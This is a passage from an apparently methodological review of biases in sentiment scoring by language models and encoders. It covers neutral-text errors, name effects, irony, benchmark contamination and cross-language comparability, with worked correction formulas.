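An experiment with Amazon product reviews contains both cases. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* tested three large language models and mDeBERTa-v3, a much smaller encoder, on 250 positive and 250 negative reviews in French and the same numbers in Japanese. Each model labelled every review positive or negative. If positive counts as +1 and negative as −1, the true average is 0. The last column, calculated from the errors, shows how far each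 model's average was from 0.

| System and language | Positive labelled negative | Negative labelled positive | Total errors | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, French | 16 | 2 | 18 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4, French | 21 | 2 | 23 | −0.076 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, French | 14 | 2 | 16 | −0.048 |
| mDeBERTa, French | 20 | 19 | 39 | −0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Japanese | 12 | 8 | 20 | −0.016 |
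| GPT-5.4, Japanese | 14 | 6 | 20 | −0.032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese | 11 | 8 | 19 | −0.012 |
| mDeBERTa, Japanese | 19 | 39 | 58 | +0.080 |

In French, mDeBERTa made more than twice as many errors as Claude Opus 4.6 but estimated average sentiment far better. A researcher who chose the model with fewer errors would therefore have obtained a worse estimate of the average.

Between 67 and 79% of the positive French reviews that the large models mislabelled contained words such as *mais* (but) or *malheureusement* (unfortunately). Most of these reviews were from satisfied customers who mentioned a flaw. Part of the error may lie in the reference labels, which came from the reviewers' star ratings. A person who saw only the text might also call some of these reviews negative.

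The answer format may have contributed too. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* that models gave negative judgements more often when choosing between two answers than when using a continuous scale. The review experiment used a two-way choice, and in Japanese the large models' errors also leaned slightly towards negative, though not significantly.

### Neutral texts

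Models have more trouble with neutral texts than with positive or negative ones. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments, all in English, that human coders had labelled neutral. They compared the models with RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on labelled tweets. The table gives the shares of these texts that each system labelled positive and negative, and the resulting average score, which would be 0 for a system without errors.

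| System | Tweets: positive / negative | Average | Reddit: positive / negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% / 21.9% | +0.42 | 32.8% / 42.7% | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% / 33.3% | −0.04 | 17.1% / 54.5% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% / 26.5% | +0.23 | 26.1% / 52.0% | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% / 35.5% | +0.19 | 25.8% / 60.4% | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% / 39.1% | +0.01 | 10.6% / 80.6% | −0.70 |
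| RoBERTa | 14.3% / 13.0% | +0.01 | 14.0% / 43.2% | −0.29 |

GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled about 62% of the neutral tweets, but the errors nearly cancelled out because it called them positive about as often as negative. On Reddit, however, it mislabelled neutral comments as negative far more often than as positive. If half the comments in a study were neutral, this error alone would lower the overall average by about 0.19. A correction calculated from the tweets would not have helped, because the bias depended on the texts as well as the model.

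Chen and colleagues think that single words trigger the errors. GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, apparently because of an association between Mondays and unwelcome work. To test this, they used a dictionary program to count words about work, money, family, death and other themes, and compared the counts with the error rates. The correlations were moderate to strong, but they had first grouped texts with similar counts and given each text its group's error rate, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would be for single texts. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

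Newer models still have the problem, though to different degrees. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 comments from the same Reddit collection with 27 emotions or "neutral". GPT-5.4-mini used "neutral" 12 percentage points less often than the human coders did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4 points less often. They used "disapproval" 18 and 16 points more often, respectively. The sample had an unusually large share of comments that coders disagreed on, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary comments.

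The small open model Qwen3-8B made the opposite error, using "neutral" 16 points too often. Three of the four models that labelled the Bengali comments described earlier overused it by an even larger margin. Too many neutral labels pull an average towards 0. If a model labels 30% of the positive posts and 30% of the negative posts neutral, an average of +0.34 becomes +0.24, while an average of 0 stays at 0.

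Combining models with opposite leanings might partly cancel those leanings out. Mabokela and colleagues attribute the gain from combining models on South African tweets to the low correlation between the models' outputs.

Two other remedies are fine-tuning and calibration. Fine-tuning on tweets cut RoBERTa's error rate on neutral tweets to 27%, but the rate was 57% when Chen and colleagues applied the same encoder to Reddit comments. Inoshita and colleagues tested calibration, which uses a sample of human labels to adjust how often a model gives each label. Their best method reduced the gap between the models' label distributions and the human coders' by 12 to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. An encoder fine-tuned on the Reddit collection came much closer to the coders than the calibrated models did.

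Neutral may remain the weakest class even after fine-tuning on the right texts. *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan* (2026) covers reviews in Russian, Kazakh and a mixture of the two. The fine-tuned encoder RemBERT had an F1 of 0.97 on positive reviews, 0.94 on negative and 0.56 on neutral. Only 4 to 5% of the reviews were neutral, so the encoder had few examples to learn from.

### Exaggerated and flattened scores

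Models can correctly rate a text as positive or negative but exaggerate how strong the sentiment is. *Limitations in cultural context* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by native Chinese speakers with those of Chinese and international models on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models agreed closely with people on whether a text was positive or negative, and did better than a traditional word list. But they generally exaggerated how intense the feeling was, how pleasant or unpleasant it was (valence) and how excited it was (arousal). They exaggerated most on words about sensory experience and on ironic sentences. The researchers suggest this is because models lack bodily experience and learn from exaggerated language online, but comparing ratings cannot test either explanation.

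Models can also keep their ratings too close to the middle of the scale. Inoshita and colleagues had four models rate 2,000 English sentences from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of Qwen3-8B's ratings was 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the dimension, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's. Staying near the middle gave it the smallest average error of the four models (0.41, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini). But its valence ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.49, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell mild feeling from strong feeling.

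If a model multiplies every text's distance from neutral by a constant k, it also multiplies the average score and any difference between two groups by k. If k is 1.3, groups whose true averages are +0.10 and +0.30 come out at +0.13 and +0.39, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.26. If k is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.10. As with a constant error, correlation with human ratings does not reveal the problem. The average stays correct only when the true average is neutral, because the errors on the two sides then cancel out.

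Models also tend to give round scores, which is mostly harmless. In *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025), five models rated statements from 0 to 100 and mostly chose multiples of 5 without being told to. If the models were simply rounding, each score would be off by at most 2.5 points, and would be too high about as often as too low.

It is unclear how common exaggeration is outside Chinese. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of emotional images correlated with human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, with similar results for words. For Russian, *REGARD* (2026) lists only the worst disagreements between models and people. In one, two models gave a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of 0.90 out of 1, while people gave it 0.43, apparently because the models took diplomatic wording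 at face value. In another, however, the models' rating was far too low. No study seems to have compared successive generations of models on exaggeration or tested a remedy for it on sentiment ratings.

### Names of countries and politicians

GPT-4o-mini scores the same Polish economic headline differently depending on which country it names, as Choczyńska found in an article published by Statistics Poland, the national statistical office. References to gender or political parties also changed the scores, but much less. Choczyńska suggests that models learn these associations from their training data.

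As a remedy, Choczyńska proposes having the GPT model mask countries and nationalities with a neutral placeholder before the headline is scored. This only works if the masking catches every clue to the country. A headline that still mentions the Kremlin, for example, points to Russia.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which concerns politicians.

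1. They chose 450 sentences from European news, 150 each with a positive, neutral and negative attitude towards the politician named, and kept only sentences in which another name would make sense.
2. They produced versions in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, with male and female forms. Native speakers checked the machine translations into the last three.
3. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, from the far left to the far right, into every sentence.
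4. Seven models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o-mini, labelled the attitude towards the named person. This made nearly 25 million labels.
5. For each sentence, they calculated the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if every name gets the same label. If 90% of the names get "negative" and 10% "neutral", the entropy is 0.47 bits.

All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent labels to the same sentences when the politician named in them changed. Politicians on the left, centre-left and centre received more positive labels than those on the right and far right. Averaged over models and sentences, Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.12 and Marine Le Pen, a leader of the French far right, scored −0.28.

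The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This is probably because the politicians were mainly people whom Western media mention often, so the models' training data contained more about them in Western languages. For Aya-Expanse-32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, the effect was also strong in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, perhaps because its developer relied heavily on training data translated from languages such as English. The experiment included no low-resource language.

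A name may be legitimate evidence of sentiment, since a European journalist who writes an ambiguous sentence about Le Pen may well mean it critically. Human coders may also react to names, and the experiment cannot show that models react more than people do, because no people scored the swapped sentences. But when the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones of the same gender, birth year and country, the labels became more consistent and accuracy rose slightly in most cases, so the real names had done slightly more harm than good.

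Using invented names did not completely remove the effect. Female names scored a little higher than male ones, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower, with several Vladimirs near the bottom of the list. The political pattern stayed much the same when the models answered with numbers or could choose only among the three labels.

More capable models are not necessarily less affected by names. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen reacted more strongly to names than their smaller versions, and more consistently across languages. In a related task, Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models descriptions of job applicants with few documented qualifications. Famous names raised the leadership ratings by 0.22 and 0.28 points in two of the models. Names mattered mainly when the text gave little evidence, because the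 models usually followed the text when it contradicted their prior knowledge. Short posts often contain little evidence, so they may be the most affected. Masking the name removed the effect, as did a reminder that the applicant might only share a famous person's name, but both changes made the models' labels for applicants' gender worse in some respects.

Whether name effects matter depends on what a study compares. Positive and negative errors may largely cancel out in an average over politicians of every party. If two newspapers mention the same people equally often, the error is about the same for both and cancels out when they are compared. But it biases the result when a study compares the tone of coverage of two parties or two countries. Filip and colleagues wrote mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine, identical except for the country, and all five models from 2023 and 2024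 scored Ukraine higher on average, for both favourable and unfavourable events.

Switching to another model may not solve the problem either. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in where "neutral" lay as model choice did. The experiment tested writing, and nobody seems to have repeated it with sentiment scoring.

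### Irony, mixed languages and spelling

Sarcastic posts usually express a complaint in positive words, so a model that reads them literally scores them too high. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), if 5% of posts are sarcastic complaints and the model labels 40% of those positive, the average score rises by 0.05 × 0.40 × 2, or 0.04. This would be enough to hide a small fall in public mood, and the rise would be larger during a scandal, when people are more sarcastic.

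*Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (2026) attributes differences between model and human labels on film reviews to complex wording, such as sarcasm or double negation, and to context that the text leaves out. For example, "childish" may be praise in a review for parents and criticism in a review for adults. Szwoch found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified political bias in Polish news inconsistently when the writer relied on irony, metaphor or historical references. But people also disagree about sarcasm. Bojić and colleagues found low agreement on it among their human coders, so some of these texts have no clear right label.

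Newer models are better at recognising criticism that is softened with praise. Japanese reviewers often put praise first, as in "the design is good, but...". mDeBERTa labelled 39 negative Japanese reviews positive, and 97% of them used indirect or positive wording. The three large models of 2026 labelled 82 to 85% of the same 39 reviews correctly. Research that the same team cites found that adding cultural context to the prompt improved labels for expressions in Asian languages.

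Mixed and informal language has had less attention. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) examines messages in Swahili, English and Sheng, the slang of young people in Kenyan cities. In one message, the writer shortens *nimeacha* ("I have stopped") to "nmeacha" and adds a slang word. The phrase "sawa tu" looks like a neutral "fine", but it can signal frustration or withdrawal depending on the emoji and the conversation. The researchers had models explain their labels by considering emoji, tone and context, which helps to reveal such cases. Models are usually given only the single message, so they have no conversation to consider.

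Errors with slang and spelling probably don't all skew scores in the same direction. A model that doesn't recognise a word may label the post "neutral" or rely on whatever English it contains. Young city-dwellers who mix languages may use English for enthusiasm and their first language for complaints, or the reverse, so relying on the English could raise or lower the average score. Dialect may be less of a problem than slang or spelling, since the old northern forms made little difference in the Albanian test.

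More training text may not be enough to fix these errors. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* (2026) analyses more than 300 runs in which a multilingual model applied what it had learned about sentiment in one language to another. Transfer worked less well the further apart the cultures were, even after the researchers controlled for differences in resources. It failed most clearly in high-context cultures, where speakers leave much unsaid. The models' internal representations distinguished between cultures, but the models did not use this distinction when assigning labels.

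### Test texts that models have already seen

If a model's training text included a test set and its human labels, the model may reproduce those labels from memory. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. It makes the model's labels in a new study look more accurate than they are, without changing the labels themselves. For example, a model that labels 70% of new tweets correctly, but has memorized the right label for a fifth of the test tweets, scores 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2, or 76%, on the test.

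*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) raised the possibility that the impressive results of early labelling studies partly reflected memorised public datasets. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched enormous collections of web text for exact copies of test items. Some benchmarks had copies online because they were made from web text, some had been reused in other tests or quizzes, and blogs and papers had quoted others as examples. Most of the contaminated entries included the answer as well as the question.

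Contamination also affects datasets in languages other than English. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) found signs of it in almost every combination of seven models and seven benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found that 36% of languages appear in only one of the datasets it surveyed. If a language's only sentiment dataset is on the web, researchers have no clean one to use instead. The doubt about GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the AfriSenti tweets therefore extends to newer models.

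Contamination can also pass from one language to another. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on translated test sets, which raised the models' scores on the English originals. Searching the training data for overlapping text could not detect this because the English wording was never there. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies the same problem with Arabic.

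Several tests need only access to the model, and each has a weakness.

- In a completion test, the model gets the beginning of a test item and has to continue it word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) shows that such tests give both false alarms and false reassurance. A model can guess a short, predictable ending without having seen it, and further training can conceal what the model has memorised.
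- In a quiz, the model has to pick the original wording of an item from among paraphrases. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so a much higher rate suggests that the model has seen the item.
- Yao and colleagues changed multiple-choice questions by replacing the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the question should find the new version easier, while one that has memorised the answers sees several familiar options. Sentiment labels offer no such options to replace.
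- A comparison by date uses datasets published before and after the model's training data ends. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used this method on GPT-3 models while allowing for differences in difficulty. For sentiment, the older and newer texts would also need labels from similar coders.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* concludes that no single method is enough. Newer models are probably affected at least as much, since *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models memorise more text word for word and that people quickly copy new benchmarks across the web. A researcher can avoid contamination by having coders label a sample of the study's own posts, ideally ones newer than the model's training data, and keeping those labels offline until the model has finished.

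### Refusals and unusable answers

Sometimes a model returns no usable label. It may refuse to process an abusive post, or write a sentence when the prompt asked for a digit. The unlabeled posts are rarely a random sample. Refusals tend to make the average score too positive, as in the earlier example of the translator that refused Hausa tweets. Malformed answers may be more common for long, ambiguous or poorly understood posts, and their effect on the average is harder to predict.

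Most labelling studies mention missing answers only in passing. Filip and colleagues repeated the request several times when a model gave an invalid answer, and left out posts that still had no valid answer. Elbouanani and colleagues chose their prompt partly to avoid invalid answers, and dropped some open models that gave inaccurate or unusable ones. The models in published results may therefore answer in the right format more reliably than the model a researcher uses. No study seems to have measured how often current models refuse to score sentiment, or whether the rate differs between languages.

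Worked examples can help a model keep to the required format. In tests by Elbouanani and colleagues, nine examples raised Llama 3 8B's F1 in Arabic from 0.43 to 0.63, though some of the gain probably came from better judgement rather than better formatting. Software can also restrict a model to the permitted labels, which rules out malformed answers. In the same tests, this did not improve F1 and sometimes lowered it. If the model cannot interpret a post, a forced label may be little better than a guess.

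A researcher can calculate how much a model's missing answers could change the average. Suppose a model labels 970 of 1,000 posts and their average score is +0.20. If the other 30 were all negative (−1), the average for all 1,000 posts would be (194 − 30) / 1,000, or +0.16. If they were all positive (+1), it would be +0.22. A coder could read the 30 posts in a few minutes and replace this range with a single figure.

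## Can sentiment scores be compared between languages?

A model's errors may barely matter in a study of one language and still create a false difference between two.

### A false difference

Suppose a model labels texts in English and in another language as "negative" or "not negative", and 30% of the texts in each language really are negative. In English, the model correctly labels 85% of the negative texts and wrongly labels 10% of the rest as negative. In the other language, it correctly labels 60% of the negative texts and wrongly labels 5% of the rest as negative. The table shows the result for 1,000 texts in each language.

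| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Negative texts | 300 | 300 |
| Negative texts that the model catches | 255 | 180 |
| Other texts that the model wrongly flags | 70 | 35 |
| Texts that the model reports as negative | 325 (32.5%) | 215 (21.5%) |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 84.5% |

The English texts appear to be 11 points more negative, although the two collections are equally negative. The model's accuracy is high in both languages, so it is of little use for detecting this error. Collecting more texts only makes the gap look more certain. With 10,000 texts in each language, the gap would be about 18 times its standard error.

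The same errors can hide a real difference. If half the texts in the other language were negative, the model would label 32.5% of all texts in that language negative (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05). It labels the same share of English texts negative when 30% of them are.

Trends within a language are safer to interpret, provided the error rates stay constant, because the reported share then moves in the same direction as the true share, but by less. If the true share of negative texts rose by 10 points in both languages, the reported share would rise by 7.5 points in English (10 × 0.75, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate) and 5.5 points in the other language. A researcher could correctly conclude that both groups had become more negative, but not that English speakers had changed more.

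Psychologists call the condition that fails here measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI systems, gives the standard definition: among cases with the same true value, the distribution of scores must not depend on the group. In the example, a truly negative text has an 85% chance of being labeled "negative" if it is in English and a 60% chance if it is not.

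### Correcting the shares

A researcher who knows the two error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (0.325 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.30 for English and (0.215 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.30 for the other language, so the false difference disappears.

The correction has to use each language's own rates. Applying the English rates to the other language gives (0.215 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 15.3%, which widens the false gap from 11 points to nearly 15. Using the average of the two languages' rates for both also widens the gap, to 17 points, with 38.5% for English and 21.5% for the other language.

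The rates are also uncertain, because they are estimated from a sample of texts that people have labelled. If native speakers label 200 texts in the other language, only about 60 will be negative, and the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 72%. When the uncertainty in both rates is included, the corrected share of negative texts has a margin of error of about 8 points. The share estimated from the native speakers' labels alone has a margin of only about 6 points, so here it is more precise than the corrected share.

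A simpler method makes better use of the same labels. The researcher subtracts the model's share from the coders' share in the labelled sample, then adds the difference to the model's share for the whole collection. In the example, the coders would find 30% and the model 21.5%, so the researcher adds 8.5 points. The margin of error falls to about 5 points. Measuring the difference between the languages to within 5 points would take about 400 labelled texts in each language with this method, and about 650 with the coders' labels alone.

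The simpler method requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the collection. If coders labelled only January posts from a collection that covers the whole year, the 8.5 points might not apply in a more negative month, because the number of missed texts grows with the number of negative ones. The formula with the two rates still works as long as the rates haven't changed.

### Nine languages and 684 comparisons

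Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested such corrections on news articles and party manifestos from nine source languages, including Bulgarian, Hebrew and Turkish. The task was related to sentiment annotation but harder. Experts had marked which of 19 human values, such as security or achievement, each sentence appealed to. Yeste and Rosso trained encoders to detect the values and compared the results with the expert labels for 14,569 sentences held out of training. The expert labels differed significantly between languages in 126 of 684 comparisons, which covered 36 language pairs for each of the 19 values.

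The next table gives the results. A size of 1 means that the method kept differences between languages at their true size on average.

| Method | Size of differences | Average error (points) | Share of the 126 differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the classifier's labels | 0.58 | 1.29 | 49% |
| Correcting counts with one set of error rates for all languages | 1.60 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Correcting counts with each language's own error rates | 1.27 | 3.43 | 10% |
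| Using only the coders' labelled documents | not reported | 1.34 | 74% |
| Adding the classifier's average error on each language's labelled documents | not reported | 0.94 | 86% |

Simple counts shrank a real 10-point difference to about 6 points. The same shrinkage affected the trends above, and it occurs whenever a classifier misses many cases and errs at similar rates in every group. Yeste and Rosso trace this explanation, and the formula with the two rates, to Forman (2008). Yeste and Rosso's own classifier had different error rates in different groups, so a single set of rates overcorrected. Separate rates for each group should solve that problem, but they were too imprecise. An average value appeared in only about 3% of sentences, so the catch rate for one value in one language was often estimated from a few dozen sentences. Negative sentiment is usually far more common, so separate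 rates would probably be less erratic in a sentiment study.

The best method applies the simple addition described above to the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels, using about 58 labelled documents per language. With about 22 per language, it was roughly as accurate as counting overall and detected more of the clear differences (60% against 51%). With about 6, it did worse than counting.

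The original dataset's organisers had machine-translated every document into English, so the classifier read only one language. Its totals for individual source languages were still wrong by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Translating everything into English therefore doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

Part of the mismatch came from the human coders, who worked in a separate team for each language. The teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but 86% of the Hebrew ones. This gap probably reflects the teams' different habits at least as much as differences in the texts, and a correction based on each team's labels restores those habits along with any real differences. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions about the methods when they compared each value's share of all the values a team had marked, which removes this gap.

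The best of the language models also tested as annotators was Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. It marked 61 to 86% too many values when prompted with examples and 54% too few after fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but those models' error rates also need checking in each language.

### An 18-fold effect that depends on English

All of these corrections require human labels, which many comparisons lack. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 chatbot answers collected in spring 2026. The questions were about 20 brands in Central and Eastern Europe, or their industries, and went to three AI providers in eight languages. An XLM-R encoder fine-tuned to recognise sentiment in tweets scored each answer. The score was 0 if "neutral" was the most likely class, and otherwise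 ranged up to +1 or down to −1 depending on the classifier's confidence.

| Language of the question | Answers | Scored negative | Scored positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,620 | 591 | 11 |
| Polish | 1,620 | 27 | 17 |
| Slovak | 1,605 | 23 | 5 |
| Estonian | 1,620 | 15 | 214 |
| Hungarian | 1,619 | 8 | 34 |
| Czech | 1,610 | 3 | 4 |
| Lithuanian | 1,620 | 1 | 57 |
| Latvian | 1,619 | 0 | 44 |

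The classifier scored 36.48% of the English answers negative and 0.68% of the answers in the other seven languages. Żatuchin estimated how much of the variance in the scores was associated with the language of the question, the brand it asked about, the provider and the prompt. Language accounted for 26.49% and brand for 1.46%, so language appeared to matter 18 times as much as brand. Without the English answers, the language share fell to 5.07%. Leaving out any other single language kept it between 26.8% and 28.0%. Removing English also cut the total variance by 65%, so the two percentages are shares of different totals, and the 21-point drop does not measure how much English contributed.

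English answers may in fact have been more critical. But of the eight languages, only English appeared in the tweets used to fine-tune the classifier. The classifier processed at most the first 512 tokens of an answer, so it may have covered less of the answers in languages that split into more tokens. It also had no information about which company an answer was supposed to judge, so criticism of a competitor would have counted the same as criticism of that company.

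By a rough calculation, either explanation would have to be extreme to account for the gap alone. If critical answers were equally common in every language and half of the English flags were false, at least 18% of all answers would be critical, and the classifier would have caught fewer than 4% of them in the other seven languages. If instead the classifier worked equally well in every language, critical answers would have to be more than 50 times as common in English as in the others. A mixture of the two seems more likely, but only readers of all eight languages could determine the proportions.

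The study has no human labels, and it tested a classifier rather than a prompted language model, so its figures don't show how well a current chatbot would score the same answers. Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, a company in this field. The published analysis is cautious, though. It corrects an earlier manuscript and withdraws that manuscript's advice on how many questions a company should ask.

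*The Language Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar pattern but interprets it more as a real difference between the answers. It also used XLM-R to score chatbot answers about brands, with 2,970 answers in each of 12 European languages. Answers in English and German scored as the most critical, and those in Estonian and Lithuanian as the most positive. The paper suggests that chatbots find more critical journalism in languages with a larger press, but acknowledges that it could not confirm this without data on media coverage. The classifier in Żatuchin's study was fine-tuned on tweets in English and German but not in Estonian or Lithuanian. If the two classifiers were similar, uneven training could produce the same order of languages even if the answers did not differ in sentiment.

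### Scoring the same content in two languages

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a model the same content in several languages. Any difference in the scores then comes from the model or the translation. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) did this with Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.132 for German tweets about vaccines and 0.012 for English translations of the same tweets. Scores for Italian tweets translated with the same software barely changed (a median difference of −0.006, against +0.085 for German), which is evidence against the translation having softened the German tweets. A moderator using a fixed threshold would have removed about four times as many of the tweets in German as in translation. The paper lists published studies that used this service to compare countries or languages,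 including one that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones.

*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* compares sentiment scores for 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations. The four encoders it tested labeled one version positive and the other negative in 3.6% to 28.7% of the pairs, depending on the model. The worst, a compressed model called mDistilBERT, scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.98 in English and +0.53 in Bengali.

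When a study compares languages, the average shift in scores matters more than the number of reversals. IndicBERT, an encoder for Indian languages, scored the English versions 0.106 higher on average, on a scale from −1 to +1, so Bengali speakers would have seemed more negative than English speakers saying the same things. mDistilBERT scored the Bengali versions 0.066 higher on average. A third encoder, Tabularis, reversed 8.6% of the pairs but had an average shift of only 0.002, because its errors in the two directions cancelled out.

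#### Prompted models on translated scenarios

Buscemi and Proverbio (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, wrote 20 short scenarios with mixed or ironic sentiment, such as "Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season". They machine-translated the scenarios into nine other languages, had native speakers correct the translations, and asked four models, all now obsolete, to rate the writer's happiness from 1 to 10.

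Each model's ratings varied by language in a different way. GPT-3.5 gave above-average ratings in German, Polish and Russian, and below-average ones in French, Italian and Japanese. GPT-4's ratings were above average in Chinese and slightly below average in Polish. Gemini Pro rated German and Chinese versions much higher than Polish and Russian ones. A study that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could therefore have wrongly reported that Polish writers had become less positive relative to writers in other languages.

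LLaMA2 7B's scores hardly varied between languages, but only because it rated nearly everything at about 8. It gave 7.8 to "Restaurant recommended by a friend. I won't listen to him again." Comparing scores between languages therefore requires consistency, but consistency alone is not enough.

The human ratings in this study cannot show which language differences were errors, because only 62 people took part, about six per language, and their ratings varied between languages at least as much as the models' did. The translations were also less equivalent than the design required. In one English scenario, the writer is jaywalking when a car hits them, while in the Italian and Polish versions the writer is using a pedestrian crossing. Another scenario describes a hotel that looked ordinary in photographs but turned out to be a pleasant surprise, and the published Japanese version leaves out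 the surprise. With only 20 scenarios, one such omission can noticeably lower a language's average.

#### The same judgements in English and Chinese

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) contains a close counterpart to the false difference in the worked example. Xu and Hu asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B whether conversations about a person with mental health difficulties contained stigmatising content. They translated the English conversations into Chinese with DeepL, a translation service, and checked the translations. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

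| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.722 |
| Precision | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Recall (catch rate) | 0.466 | 0.428 | 0.547 | 0.441 |
| Share flagged as stigmatising | 23% | 22% | 28% | 22% |

The conversations were the same in both languages, so about 47% were stigmatising in each. Precision was nearly equal, so a conversation that Qwen3 flagged was about as likely to be stigmatising in Chinese as in English. But Qwen3 missed more of the stigmatising conversations in Chinese, which would have made Chinese speakers seem about 5 points less prejudiced.

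In a related test, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts on four levels. Accuracy was again similar in the two languages, but the errors tended to go in different directions. Qwen3 underestimated 46 posts only in Chinese and 17 only in English, and the figures for GPT-4o were 43 and 11. Both languages have plenty of training data, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the difference. Xu and Hu suggest that the models have learned different social attitudes along with each language. Their design cannot confirm this. It also changed the language of the instruction along with that of the text, so the shift might be smaller with one English instruction for both.

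A translation error could produce the same pattern, so Xu and Hu repeated the tests with a different translation method. The results mostly pointed in the same direction but varied in size. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check for a political questionnaire rather than sentiment. Most of the shifts it checked between languages held up under a second, independent translation, but Mistral Large's economic shift between Spanish and English shrank from −1.72 to −1.19 and was no longer robust.

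#### Rankings and levels

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had GPT-5 mini grade customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six other models had written the dialogues separately in each language from the same specifications. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that if the grading worked equally well in all three languages, it should rank the six models in much the same order. The rankings were stable for grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, they report rank correlations near or below zero (−0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian), and conclude that judgements about a whole conversation do not transfer between languages.

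The coherence finding is doubtful because the average scores in the same article put the six models in almost the same order in all three languages, which would give correlations above 0.8. The grammar scores are more useful for sentiment research. The order of the models was stable, but every model scored lower in Estonian than in Finnish. Either the models write worse Estonian or the judge is stricter about it, and a stable ranking doesn't show which. A stable ranking of newspapers by sentiment would have the same problem.

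Newer models may be more consistent across languages, though the evidence comes from political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares eight models' answers to identical Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the choice of languages. Researchers can test a candidate model's consistency on parallel texts without human labels.

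### What parallel texts miss

If a model scores the same content differently in two languages, its scores for those languages are not comparable without a correction. Matching scores on translated texts are weaker evidence that the scores are comparable, because translations are usually cleaner than native texts, with standard spelling and little slang, code-mixing or local irony. A model could correctly score an English complaint translated into Swahili and still misread "sawa tu" in a real message from Nairobi. Error rates measured on translations therefore probably understate errors on native posts, especially in languages with little training data.

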